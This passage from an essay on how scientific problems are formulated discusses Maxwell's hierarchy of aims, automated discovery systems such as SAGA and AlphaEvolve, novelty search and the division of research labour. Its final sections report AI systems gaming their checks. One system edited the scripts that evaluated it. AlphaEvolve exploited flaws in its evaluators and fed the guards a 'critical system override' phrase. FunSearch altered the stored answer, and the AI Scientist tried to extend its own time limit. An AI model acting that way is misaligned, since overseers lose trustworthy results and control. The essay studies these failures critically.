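The regress stops wherever somebody can recognise success without a further formula. Simon argued about the *Meno* that a searcher needs only a test for success, and people can often apply a high-level test that they could not turn into a lower-level formula. For example, a doctor who has no idea how to score molecules can tell whether a patient has recovered. We can therefore still treat formulating a problem as a search, but this does not show that the whole process is optimisation, because the highest-level judgement of success does not come from any function in the system.

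### Nicholas Maxwell's hierarchy of aims

The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell has worked on this problem for decades. In *The Rationality of Scientific Discovery* (1974), he asked how scientists can choose rationally between rival aims for science, given that different aims lead them to accept different theories from the same evidence.

Maxwell first argues that the aims of science already contain assumptions. Newton's law of gravitation could be altered to say that gravity will repel instead of attract from the start of 2050. The altered law would fit every observation made so far just as well. There are infinitely many such rivals, and if physicists had to test them all, they would never do anything else. Physicists ignore them, and Maxwell thinks they are right to, but in doing so they assume that the universe does not follow such laws. Their real aim is therefore something like "find the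 unified theory that fits the evidence, supposing that there is one", rather than simply "find the theory that fits the evidence".

Any specific version of this assumption is probably false. Physicists once supposed that everything consisted of particles that act on each other by contact, then of points that exert forces at a distance, then of fields, then of quantum fields. If the aim contains a guess that is probably wrong, scientists should criticise and improve the guess as they learn more. Maxwell (2019), in *A New Task for Philosophy of Science*, arranges the assumptions in levels so that they can do this without changing everything at once:

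- Level 7: we can go on learning enough about our surroundings to live.
- Level 6: we can make some conjecture about the universe that helps us improve our methods.
- Level 5: the universe is comprehensible in some way.
- Level 4: everything happens according to one unified pattern of physical law.
- Level 3: the best current idea of that pattern, perhaps string theory.
- Level 2: the accepted theories of physics.
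- Level 1: the experimental results.

Scientists keep levels 6 and 7 permanently, because these assumptions can help the search for knowledge and cannot hinder it. At each level from 5 down to 3, they accept the assumption that best fits the level above and supports the most successful research at levels 1 and 2.

This stops the regress, and it shows that an aim can change for good reasons while something above it stays fixed. But the permanent levels have so little content that they hardly help to rank aims. The choice between aims therefore depends mostly on the other condition, which favours whichever assumption has led to the most empirical progress. That standard is also fixed, but people have to apply it, and whether one research programme has made more progress than another depends partly on how much they value scope compared with accuracy. Kuhn's problem of how to weigh criteria therefore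 arises again one level up.

The hierarchy also does not determine which truths are worth having. Maxwell himself says that counting the leaves on trees contributes nothing to science unless the count is part of some larger project. Science aims at truths that matter to people, so its aims contain value judgements as well as guesses about the universe. He wants scientists to criticise the value judgements too, but empirical success cannot settle them as it can settle whether to look for particles or fields.

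### SAGA

Two recent systems try to automate part of this process. Du, Yu and colleagues built SAGA, which changes its objectives as it runs (*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, 2025). It uses large language models, programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can write prose and code.

The user gives SAGA a goal in ordinary language. In the outer loop, a planner proposes objectives, an implementer writes a program to score each one, an optimiser finds candidates that score well, and an analyser examines the best candidates and reports what is wrong with them. The planner then adds, drops or reweights objectives, and the loop repeats. The optimiser's search is the inner loop. In its usual form, a language model combines good candidates into new ones, and the system scores them and keeps the best. Scientists can revise both the planner's proposals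 and the analyser's reports, comment only on the reports, or let SAGA run by itself.

The simplest example of why the objectives might need to change is a chemical engineering task, designing a plant that separates an alcohol from water. A program that scored designs only by the purity of the products found a plant that separated the liquids completely but included equipment that did nothing, because the score didn't penalise it. SAGA added objectives for capital cost and the flow of material, and its plants were cheaper and separated the liquids almost as well.

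The main task was to design antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*. Du and colleagues compared SAGA with a version that had the same optimiser but kept its initial objectives. The fixed version raised predicted antibacterial activity but worsened other properties, and its molecules scored much lower on drug-likeness, a standard measure of how closely a molecule resembles existing drugs. In the full system, the analyser identified a trade-off between activity and drug-likeness. It also found that the best-scoring molecules had too many chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner then added a score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug-likeness, and more of the later molecules passed the researchers' checks. SAGA's objectives also improved the results of an older molecule-designing program, so the benefit did not come only from SAGA's own optimiser.

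The team then made and tested SAGA's top 28 molecules. Four stopped more than 80 per cent of bacterial growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre, but only when combined with a second substance that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to penetrate. One of the four had little toxicity to human cells at the dose that worked, though that dose was the full 128 micrograms per millilitre. It is unlike any known antibiotic, which is valuable because bacteria are becoming resistant to the existing ones. The most potent of the four needed only 16 micrograms per millilitre but was toxic. Du and colleagues seem right to describe the non-toxic compound as a starting point whose potency and permeability need more work.

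In a second laboratory test, the team made 24 nanobodies, small antibodies of a type found in camels and their relatives, to target PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to escape the immune system. Three of the 24 bound to it. The combined score that SAGA had developed separated these three from the other 21 (p = 0.03), but none of the individual measures did. This is weak evidence that the score would work on another set of nanobodies, because the test had only three successes and compared many measures.

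All the molecules in these tests came from the full system, so the tests show that SAGA can find some working molecules, but not that it finds more than the version with fixed objectives would have. The evidence that changing the objectives helps comes from computed scores. Those scores were at least independent in one respect, because the researchers chose them in advance and SAGA had no access to them while it ran.

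### Forty-two objectives for one solver

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a problem where a computer can check success exactly. In a 3-SAT puzzle, each variable is true or false, and each clause names three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The goal is to satisfy every clause. The puzzles were "planted", meaning the program that generated them hid a solution in each. The candidates were solvers, programs that start from a rough guess and adjust it step by step.

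The best solver is the one that needs the fewest steps on large puzzles, but testing every candidate on them would take too long. Solvers that are quick on small puzzles often slow down badly on large ones, so the researchers' original objective fitted curves to a solver's results on smaller puzzles and extrapolated them to 2,000 variables. Language models wrote more objectives during the search, which ended with 42 objectives, including the original, and 414 solvers.

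To pool the objectives, the system measures how closely any two of them agree, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. For two rankings of the same candidates, τ is the number of candidate pairs they put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose two objectives rank three solvers A, B, C, a third ranks them A, C, B, and a fourth ranks them C, B, A. The first two agree completely (τ = 1). Each of them agrees with the third on two of the three pairs (τ = 1/3) and with the fourth on none (τ = −1).

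An objective's weight is its median agreement with all the others, or zero if the median is negative. In the example, the first three objectives each have a median of 1/3 and get equal weights, while the fourth has a median of −1 and gets zero weight. The system also reduces the weight of older objectives, then combines the rankings with a weighted Borda count. Adding a poor candidate can therefore change the order of two better ones in the pooled ranking, which is a weakness of the Borda count.

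The researchers point out a worse problem. If the fourth objective is the only good one, this procedure suppresses it. In the actual search, a group of 23 similar objectives held 74 per cent of the weight. Another language model, the meta-agent, reviewed the objectives and could adjust their weights, but after its last effective review the group's share was 90 per cent. Agreement between objectives is evidence of quality only if their errors are at least partly independent, and the same language model had written nearly all the objectives.

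The search still produced a good solver. On new puzzles with 2,560 variables, the leading solver needed a median of about 655,000 steps. The original solver, after separate tuning, had solved fewer than half of its puzzles after 25 million steps, so its median was more than 38 times higher.

The researchers ran the search again with other objectives to test whether the pooled objectives were responsible for the result. They compared the runs by the largest puzzle size at which a solver could finish more than half of 100 puzzles within a set number of steps. Every run started from a solver that could handle puzzles with 453 variables.

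| Objective | New solvers tried | Largest size solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled objectives | 166 | 1,280 |
| Pooled objectives without the meta-agent | 166 | 905 |
| Researchers' original objective, first run | 166 | 2,560 |
| Researchers' original objective, second run | 166 | 640 |
| One objective written by a language model | 62 | 905 |
| Share of puzzles solved at 320 variables | 62 | 453 |
| Average of the logarithms of the step counts, two runs | 62 and 57 | 453 in both |

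Two runs with the original objective held fixed gave the best result and one of the poorer ones. The first also produced the fastest solver in the study, which needed about 68,000 steps at 1,810 variables, compared with 125,000 for the leading solver from the pooled search. The two runs had identical settings, so luck alone can change the result by a factor of four. One pooled run at 1,280, or two if we count the original campaign's 1,810, is too little evidence to show whether pooling is better or worse than a good fixed objective. The bottom rows suggest that a bad fixed objective is a serious handicap, although those runs were shorter.

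The best evidence for pooling is how it ranks solvers. The original objective ranked one solver second out of 414 because its results on small puzzles followed a very regular curve, although nobody had tested it beyond 320 variables. The pooled ranking put it 172nd. Pooling protects a search from one kind of mistake, which is useful when nobody knows in advance whether their objective is good.

### How much the human goal still fixes

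During the original campaign, the system found better ways to measure what the researchers had asked for, which looks like learning, but it did not find a better goal. Its early objectives extrapolated from small puzzles, and the later ones rewarded the largest size that a solver had actually handled. The meta-agent eventually reduced the weight of the researchers' own objective to zero. But the goal that the researchers had written for it already included the instruction "Prioritize robust scaling, with focus on large-N behaviors", where N is the number of variables, and a warning that solvers can look good on small puzzles and fail on large ones.

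SAGA's changes are mostly of the same kind. In a task to design magnets with low supply-chain risk, it began with an index of that risk. In one run, it later introduced a different index that penalises rare-earth elements directly. The new index was perhaps an improvement, but the aim was still a magnet with secure supplies.

Finding better measures is part of formulating a problem. Chemists and engineers spend a lot of time on it, and before these systems they had to do it by trial and error. In Battleday and Gershman's terms, both systems revise some of the constraints on a solution but not the domain. SAGA's users choose whether it looks for a small molecule or a nanobody, and Du and colleagues say it would have to be extended to start from a disease and make that choice itself.

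In the 3-SAT study, the fixed domain caused a problem that none of the 42 objectives could detect. The goal was an algorithm for hard 3-SAT puzzles in general, but every puzzle in the search had a planted solution. In later tests on hard puzzles without planted solutions, the leading solver needed about 124,000 steps at 640 variables, while the tuned original needed 71,000. The leading solver was still faster on an easier set of puzzles without planted solutions. A person who had asked early on whether planted puzzles were representative might have changed the set of puzzles, but the system could only write new ways of scoring results on the puzzles it had.

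SAGA has a related limit. If its implementer cannot find a reliable way to compute an objective, the planner has to choose another. That is sensible for a program that has to score thousands of molecules, but it steers the problem towards what existing software can calculate. Lavoisier, by contrast, thought the weight of gases mattered and had equipment built to measure it.

When Zhang and colleagues gave their system more freedom in preliminary experiments, it drifted from its goal, altered the scripts that evaluated its solvers and selected favourable results. They therefore fixed the tests and let only the objectives change. This resembles Nicholas Maxwell's hierarchy, which has permanent assumptions at the top and revisable levels below, but their fixed tests describe one particular task, whereas Maxwell's permanent assumptions have almost no content.

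A broader goal would leave more of the formulation to the program. "Find a treatment for this infection" leaves open whether to design a small molecule or an antibody, and "reduce deaths from infection" leaves open whether to design a drug at all. But broader goals are harder to test. A computer can estimate a molecule's activity in moments, while finding out whether a treatment saves lives takes a clinical trial. Until then, the program must rely on narrower measures, and someone has to judge whether they still serve the goal. Battleday and Gershman think scientists learn this kind of judgement largely from other people, as when a supervisor teaches a student which problems matter and which explanations count.

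## Why following the score can lead away from the goal

A search that follows the score can fail even when the goal is worth reaching and the best candidate has the highest score, because the intermediate candidates that lead to it may score badly. This is why BACON would have missed Kepler's law if it had kept only candidates that improved the score.

Computer scientists call a score deceptive if it points a search in the wrong direction. A finger trap, for example, is a woven tube that tightens around a finger at each end when the wearer pulls. The wearer has to push their fingers together first to get out, so anyone who measured progress by how far apart their fingers were would stay stuck.

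### Robots in a maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) deliberately built a deceptive problem. A simulated robot had to get from one point in a maze to another within a fixed time. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four more showed roughly where the goal was. Each candidate was a small neural network that turned these readings into steering and speed. The search started with very simple networks, made altered copies of the ones that scored well, and gradually added parts.

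The researchers ran this procedure with three scores. The first was a constant minus the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the goal. This objective is right in that a robot at the goal scores highest. But the maze had dead ends that ran towards the goal, and a robot in one of them scored better than a robot partway along the correct route.

The second score ignored the goal and measured only how unusual a robot's behaviour was:

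ρ(x) = (1/k) [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the robot's behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. The novelty of x is its average distance from these neighbours. In the maze, a robot's behaviour was its final position, and "dist" was the squared distance between two final positions. If k is 3 and the nearest three endings are 1, 2 and 2 units away, the novelty is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. If later robots also end nearby, so that the nearest three are all 1 unit away, the same ending has a novelty of only 1. Repeated visits to a place soon make it less novel, so the search shifts to other places.

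As a control, the third score was a random number.

| Score | Easier maze, runs solved | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the easier maze, goal-directed search needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with about 18,000 for novelty search. In the harder maze, goal-directed search did no better than choosing at random. The final positions in a typical goal-directed run clustered in the dead ends, while those from novelty search covered the maze fairly evenly.

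Lehman and Stanley found a similar but smaller difference when they evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots scored by distance travelled. Early in such a search every robot falls over, so scoring by distance favours the ones that fall furthest, which is a poor start for learning to walk.

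These results do not show that every score based on the goal would fail, since a score that measured the remaining distance along the corridors would not have favoured the dead ends. Computing that distance requires knowing the route, which a map of the maze would show. In science, however, working out how many steps separate a half-formed idea from the answer would often require already knowing the answer.

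Novelty search still needs the test for success that Simon asked for. The program had to check after each trial whether the robot had reached the goal in order to determine when to stop.

### The stepping-stone argument

Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), a book for general readers, extends the lesson of the maze to science, technology and art. It treats any achievement as the result of a search through the space of possible things. People reach distant goals through stepping stones, which are earlier achievements that make the next ones possible. Stanley and Lehman argue that stepping stones rarely resemble what they lead to. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which nobody had developed for computing. The microwave oven came from the magnetron, a radar component, after Percy Spencer noticed in 1946 that one had melted the chocolate in his pocket.

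Someone in the nineteenth century who wanted a computer and scored each invention by its resemblance to one would have seen no value in research on vacuum tubes, which early electronic computers later used. Stanley and Lehman therefore call a distant objective a "false compass". They accept that objectives work well for modest goals, which are only one step beyond what already exists. For ambitious goals, they recommend collecting whatever is new and interesting, without expecting to arrive anywhere in particular.

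Their best evidence besides the maze comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose the most appealing picture from a set, the program produced variations on it, and other visitors could continue from any published picture. One line of descent passed through pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and reached a convincing skull after 74 generations.

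In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used the same software to try to recreate six Picbreeder pictures, but replaced the visitors with a score for resemblance to the target picture. They ran the program 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations, with ten times as many pictures per generation as on the website. The program recreated the simplest picture in 14 runs and never recreated the skull. It recreated a picture of an eye once, after 4,840 generations, although a visitor had reached it in 12. A more accurate measure of resemblance would not have helped, because the eye's early ancestors looked nothing like an eye and would have scored even worse.

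The comparison is not quite fair to objectives, though. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that the website's users evolved almost 10,000 pictures in seven years. The researchers chose the skull after it had turned up, and no visitor had been asked to produce it. Finding some good picture is much easier than finding one particular picture, whatever the method. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person trying to evolve the skull again from scratch would find it virtually impossible. So the experiment is good evidence that an open search can find valuable things, but it doesn't show that people who need a skull should stop aiming for one. Woolley and Stanley suggest judging a search by whether it regularly finds something interesting. That standard might satisfy a mathematician who would be happy with any good theorem, but not a doctor who needs a drug for tuberculosis.

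The historical examples have a similar weakness. The engineers who built magnetrons for radar had an objective, as did the inventors of the vacuum tube, who wanted to detect and amplify signals. The history of technology is therefore consistent with many people pursuing modest objectives and others finding new uses for the results. This is a reason not to judge all research by one distant goal, but it doesn't count against having objectives.

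Some searches with ambitious objectives have also succeeded. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research that Lehman co-wrote, describes a move that the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in 2016. The move broke the rules of thumb that players learn as children, but AlphaGo won the game, and human players now use the idea. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. In 40 days it found the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with better ones of its own.

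AlphaGo Zero was rewarded for winning, which was exactly the goal. This objective was not deceptive, partly because the program's opponent was always about as strong as the program itself, so a slightly better player won slightly more often. Most research has no comparable way to reward small improvements. For example, a slightly better idea about an incurable disease may still not lead to a cure.

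Mathematics is a more awkward case for Stanley and Lehman. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point at which a smooth flow breaks down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 AI agents at the problem. Stanley and Lehman could reply that by 2026 the proof was only one stepping stone away. But if nobody can tell beforehand how far away a goal is, the advice to pursue only modest goals is hard to follow.

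### Is novelty just another objective?

The maze experiments are compatible with treating discovery as optimisation, because novelty is an objective too. The program gives every candidate a novelty score and selects for higher scores, and Lehman and Stanley agree that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty". Unlike a chemical yield, the score changes as the record of past candidates grows, but so does expected information gain. The experiments do count against the narrower and more natural idea that closeness to the goal is the best quantity to maximise during a search.

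A candidate's novelty also depends on how researchers choose to describe it. A robot's final position is a convenient description when the task is to reach a place. Lehman and Stanley tested how much this choice mattered in the harder maze. Recording 200 positions along the robot's route made no significant difference, and neither did most attempts to make the description coarser. Novelty search solved the maze consistently even when they divided it into four squares and recorded only which one the robot ended in. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots in opposite parts of the maze could be equally far from the goal, so a robot that reached a promising new area might not count as new.

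A description can therefore be very rough as long as it preserves the differences that matter, but someone has to judge which differences those are. A chemist could describe a molecule by its structure, by the proteins it binds to or by its effect on living cells, and a search for novelty would find different molecules in each case. Choosing among these descriptions is part of formulating the problem, so novelty search still requires that work.

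Novelty is also a weaker guide when there are more ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so robots could wander into the empty space around it. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the goal-directed search in 2. Robots could keep reaching new places outside the maze without learning anything about how to get through it.

Stanley and Lehman answer that the world usually limits the search. A robot that keeps bumping into things soon runs out of new places to go, so it has to learn to steer. This explains the enclosed maze well, but much of science is more like the open one. Chemists could make new molecules forever without finding a useful one, and a computer can prove an unlimited number of new theorems of the form "this number plus that number equals a third".

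Some newer methods, called quality-diversity algorithms, combine the two kinds of score. They group candidates by some characteristic and keep the best candidate in each group. In the nickel search, for example, such a program could keep the highest-yielding recipe for each of the 50 ligands and create new recipes by altering any of these. A recipe with a yield of 5 per cent would be kept if it was the best for its ligand, and altering it might lead to a better one.

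Some evidence suggests that the goal is most useful late in a search. Lehman and Stanley describe a replication of the maze study in which rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones. Combining the two still requires a good description, and the number of groups grows quickly as features are added. Six features with ten possible values each give a million groups, far more than a chemist could fill by experiment.

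### Is science stuck in a local optimum?

Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that science as a whole has the robots' problem. He imagines a space of all possible scientific frameworks, each with its own concepts, mathematics and methods. A framework f has a cost C(f), which combines what it fails to predict, how hard its predictions are to compute, and how far it obscures the structure of nature. The best framework has the lowest cost. Science, in his account, approaches it through small improvements:

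fₜ₊₁ = fₜ − η∇C(fₜ)

The gradient ∇C is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so subtracting it moves toward lower cost, and η is the speed at which scientists accept changes. Engineers train neural networks with the same formula. The process stops wherever the gradient is zero, which can be at a local optimum. Mabrok believes that present science is close to one, and that human habits of thought, familiar mathematics and academic institutions keep it there. Reviewers, for example, learned the established methods as students and use them to judge any alternative.

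One of Mabrok's examples is the theory of how wings produce lift. The version engineers learn dates from the early twentieth century and requires a wing with one sharp trailing edge, so it does not cover insects' wings. In 2022, Haithem Taha and a colleague published a theory based on a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics that the pioneers of flight could have used but didn't. Mabrok reports that it includes the older theory as a special case. If so, a better approach went unused for about a century. But examples like this exist only where somebody eventually found the alternative, so they cannot show how many better frameworks are still undiscovered.

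A later result has weakened Mabrok's most detailed example. He took the long failure to settle the Navier–Stokes problem as a sign that the difficulty might lie in describing fluids with differential equations at all, but the solution that OpenAI published uses those same equations. The answer still gives him some support, because equations that can break down are unlikely to describe a real fluid, made of molecules, in every situation. It also leaves open his question of whether another formalism would make turbulence easier to understand.

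The larger problem is whether theories have a single cost. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each of the three parts of C, which is the problem Kuhn raised. Mabrok regrets that physicists adopted Josiah Willard Gibbs's vector calculus instead of the algebra William Clifford published in 1878, which unifies several kinds of mathematics that physicists now use separately. But he also says Gibbs's system was simpler to teach. A framework that is easier to teach is presumably less obscure, so Gibbs's system may have the lower cost if clarity is given enough weight.

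A gradient requires both a single score and changes that can be made as small as we like. A physicist can change the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation from 2 to 2.001 and see whether the predictions improve, but there are no such small steps between vector calculus and Clifford's algebra.

Mabrok could drop the calculus and say only that no small change to present science would improve it much. He would then have to specify which changes are small, and that depends on how people write their ideas down. AM's tiny edits to Lisp programs, for example, could produce ideas that look quite different in ordinary language. A framework could therefore be a local optimum in one notation but not in another.

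Taken literally, the claim also seems false. If small changes no longer brought significant improvements, ordinary research would have almost stopped making progress, and it clearly hasn't. It is much more plausible that scientists often keep improving an established framework when a neglected one would eventually serve them better. This weaker claim is enough to support Mabrok's advice to fund some work that challenges basic assumptions, and his warning that AI could make existing frameworks harder to leave by speeding up work within them. Researchers have already measured some narrowing of topics among scientists who use AI.

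### Ten researchers and two methods

Unlike a single robot, which has to turn round at a dead end, a community of researchers can pursue several approaches at once. Kuhn valued disagreement among scientists for this reason. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that the most reasonable choice for each scientist can be a bad choice for the community. He begins with the phlogiston theory, which almost every chemist in Europe favoured in the 1770s but which had been abandoned by 1804.

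Suppose ten researchers want to find the structure of a molecule and can use method A or method B. Each method needs at least three people, and extra people don't improve its chances. With enough people, A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3. If every researcher chooses the more promising method, all ten use A and the group succeeds with probability 0.6. If seven use A and three use B, the group fails only if both methods fail, which has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the group succeeds with probability 0.72.

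The calculation assumes that the two methods succeed or fail independently. If B could work only in cases where A works too, the split would add nothing. If B's chance of success were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the split would raise the group's chance only from 0.6 to 0.62. Diversity is therefore worth having when the second-best approach has a reasonable chance of working and fails for different reasons than the best one.

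Kitcher thought that scientists who want fame might divide the work better than scientists who care only about the truth. Suppose seven people work on method A, which has a 0.6 chance of success, and three work on method B, which has a 0.3 chance. Each successful method earns one prize, which its team shares equally. Each person on A can then expect 0.6/7, or about 0.086 of a prize, and each person on B 0.3/3, or 0.1. Anyone who switched would join a larger team and expect only 0.075, so selfish researchers would stay where they are. *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, a commentary on Kitcher, quotes his remark that vices "from greed to fraud" may play a constructive role.

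But the prize would not create the split. If all ten researchers are using A, anyone who moves alone to B gets nothing, because B needs three people. Somebody has to coordinate the move, and a funder who backs only the method with the best prospects won't do it. Stanley and Lehman suggest reserving some research money for proposals on which expert reviewers strongly disagree. That money could pay for a team on B even if most reviewers preferred A.

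In science, most of the credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this custom helps allocate researchers efficiently among competing programmes. Society usually gains little when a second team discovers the same thing, so there is a case for rewarding only the first.

In the example with ten researchers, suppose that only the first successful team gets the prize, and that if both methods succeed, each team is equally likely to be first. Team A then wins with probability 0.51 and team B with probability 0.21, so each of the three people on B can expect 0.07. If one of them moved to A, B would have too few people to succeed, and the person who moved would share A's full 0.6 with seven others and expect 0.075. The priority rule therefore breaks up a division of labour that was stable when both teams could win a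 prize. The result would be different if one person could make a useful start on B and each extra person added a little less, because someone working on B alone would then have a fair chance of winning the whole prize.

These models also assume that scientists know a great deal. In the example, everyone knows the two probabilities and how many people are using each method. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon examined Kitcher's and Strevens's models and found that slightly weakening two key assumptions made the models behave very differently. In a summary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg concludes that the models are not robust enough to show that the priority rule produces the best division of labour.

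Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the argument for the priority rule assumes published findings can be replicated. Someone who repeats an experiment comes second by definition and gets little credit, so the rule discourages people from checking results. In the example, if team A announced a wrong result, team B might give up, and nobody would have a reason to look for the mistake.

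### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) presents a different model, in which scientists do not know the prospects of each approach beforehand. Each point on a simulated landscape represents an approach to a topic, and its height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn from it. The landscape is mostly flat, with two smooth hills. Simulated scientists start at random points and move one step at a time.

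The model compares three rules for moving. Independent scientists climb without paying attention to anyone else. Followers prefer approaches that others have tried successfully. Mavericks prefer approaches that nobody has tried, so they behave rather like novelty search. Weisberg and Muldoon found that groups of followers did worse than independent scientists, while groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive, because they had better discoveries to follow.

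In 2015, J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson traced part of the followers' poor performance in this model to a mistake in how the program moved them. They also argued that seeking out untried approaches need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that a community learns more by mixing different kinds of searcher.

They also replaced the two smooth hills with more rugged landscapes, where neighbouring approaches can differ greatly in value. On such a landscape, a colleague's success is weak evidence about the approaches next to it, and they concluded that one should doubt the benefits of learning from others there. Ruggedness also limits what a maverick can learn from one discovery about where to look for the next. The ten researchers gain from splitting up even without the kind of pattern that Newell and Simon thought a search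 needs, but only because they already know that B is worth trying.

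## What happens when a score stands in for the real aim

Lehman and Stanley's robots got stuck in dead ends before they reached the place with the highest score. A search can also find the highest-scoring candidate and still fail, if the score is only a proxy for what people want. Goodhart's law, which began as a 1975 remark about monetary policy, applies to scientific search too, and part of the reason is purely statistical.

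### How a search selects for error

Suppose each candidate's proxy score is the sum of its true value and a measurement error. The value and the error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A high score can come from a high value, a large positive error or both. Since value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so a candidate with a score of s has an expected true value of s/2.

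The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. The winner's expected true value is only 2.3.

| Candidates tried | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
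| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The gap between the winner's score and its true value widens because a larger search selects more strongly for lucky errors as well as for value. But the true value still rises, so in this case a larger search is worthwhile as long as nobody treats the winning score as the true value. Measurement quality matters a great deal. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 7.2 but has an expected true value of only 1.4.

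### Rare errors and repeated ones

Many evaluators are accurate nearly all the time but occasionally very wrong, whereas under a normal distribution very large errors almost never happen. Suppose that, on top of the ordinary error, one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds 20 points to its score. The best of 100 candidates then has an expected true value of about 1.6. Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one faulty score, and a candidate with a faulty score almost always wins. Because the fault is unrelated to quality, the winner's expected true value falls to about 1.0, even though the search covered ten times as many candidates.

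A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors follow a power law, for example, and the true values follow a bell curve, the winner's expected true value eventually falls back towards 0, the average for all candidates, while its score keeps rising. If instead the true values have heavy tails, with a few drugs vastly better than all the others, and the errors are modest, the highest scores mostly belong to good drugs.

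These calculations assume that errors occur at random, but an automated search makes new candidates by altering the ones that scored well. If a candidate scores well by accidentally triggering a fault in the evaluator, the search will make variations of it, and many of them will trigger the same fault. An error that affected one candidate in 1,000 can soon affect most of them. A search that writes computer code may even be able to change the evaluator.

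### Exploited evaluators

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe several such cases in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator supplied by the user scores the results. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of the problems and matched it on 36. But the researchers report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluator.

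One problem concerns how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. The function f is never negative and has a total area of 1. Its overlap at a shift of t is the integral of f(x)f(x + t), and its score is the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had found a function that scores about 0.37 and proved that none can score above 0.411. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score.

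The irregular functions got inflated scores because of how the evaluator estimated integrals. Computers typically estimate an integral from a function's values at a limited number of points. In the simplest case, a function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else appears to have an area of 1, although its true area is 0. Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the search to step functions with steps of fixed width, which had worked well on similar problems. The proven limit of 0.411 made the inflated scores obvious here. Without such a limit, a slightly inflated score could easily pass for a discovery.

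In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to solve a logic puzzle with three guards in front of three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about what is behind Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee the $110. But the evaluator used a cheap language model to play the guards, which often answered complicated questions wrongly, so the perfect strategy earned only $83 on average.

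AlphaEvolve then tried simpler wordings and, when these did not help enough, began to manipulate the guards. The final program told them that a "critical system override" required them to be truthful, and it earned the full $110. An earlier version had already solved the puzzle, but the evaluator's errors gave that solution a lower score than the trick, so further optimisation replaced it.

A score can also mislead without any cheating. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n but scored it only on values of n that are perfect squares. It found the optimum for those values, such as 45 tiles for n = 36, but its results for other values were inconsistent.

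Dharna and colleagues report that FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, interfered more directly by finding the correct answer in the computer's memory and changing it to one that was easier to match. The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, tried to raise its time limit from two hours to four when an experiment took too long, instead of making its code faster. Its developers found these attempts easy to spot, but they wonder how well people will be able to supervise more capable systems.

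### Are the predicted crystals real?

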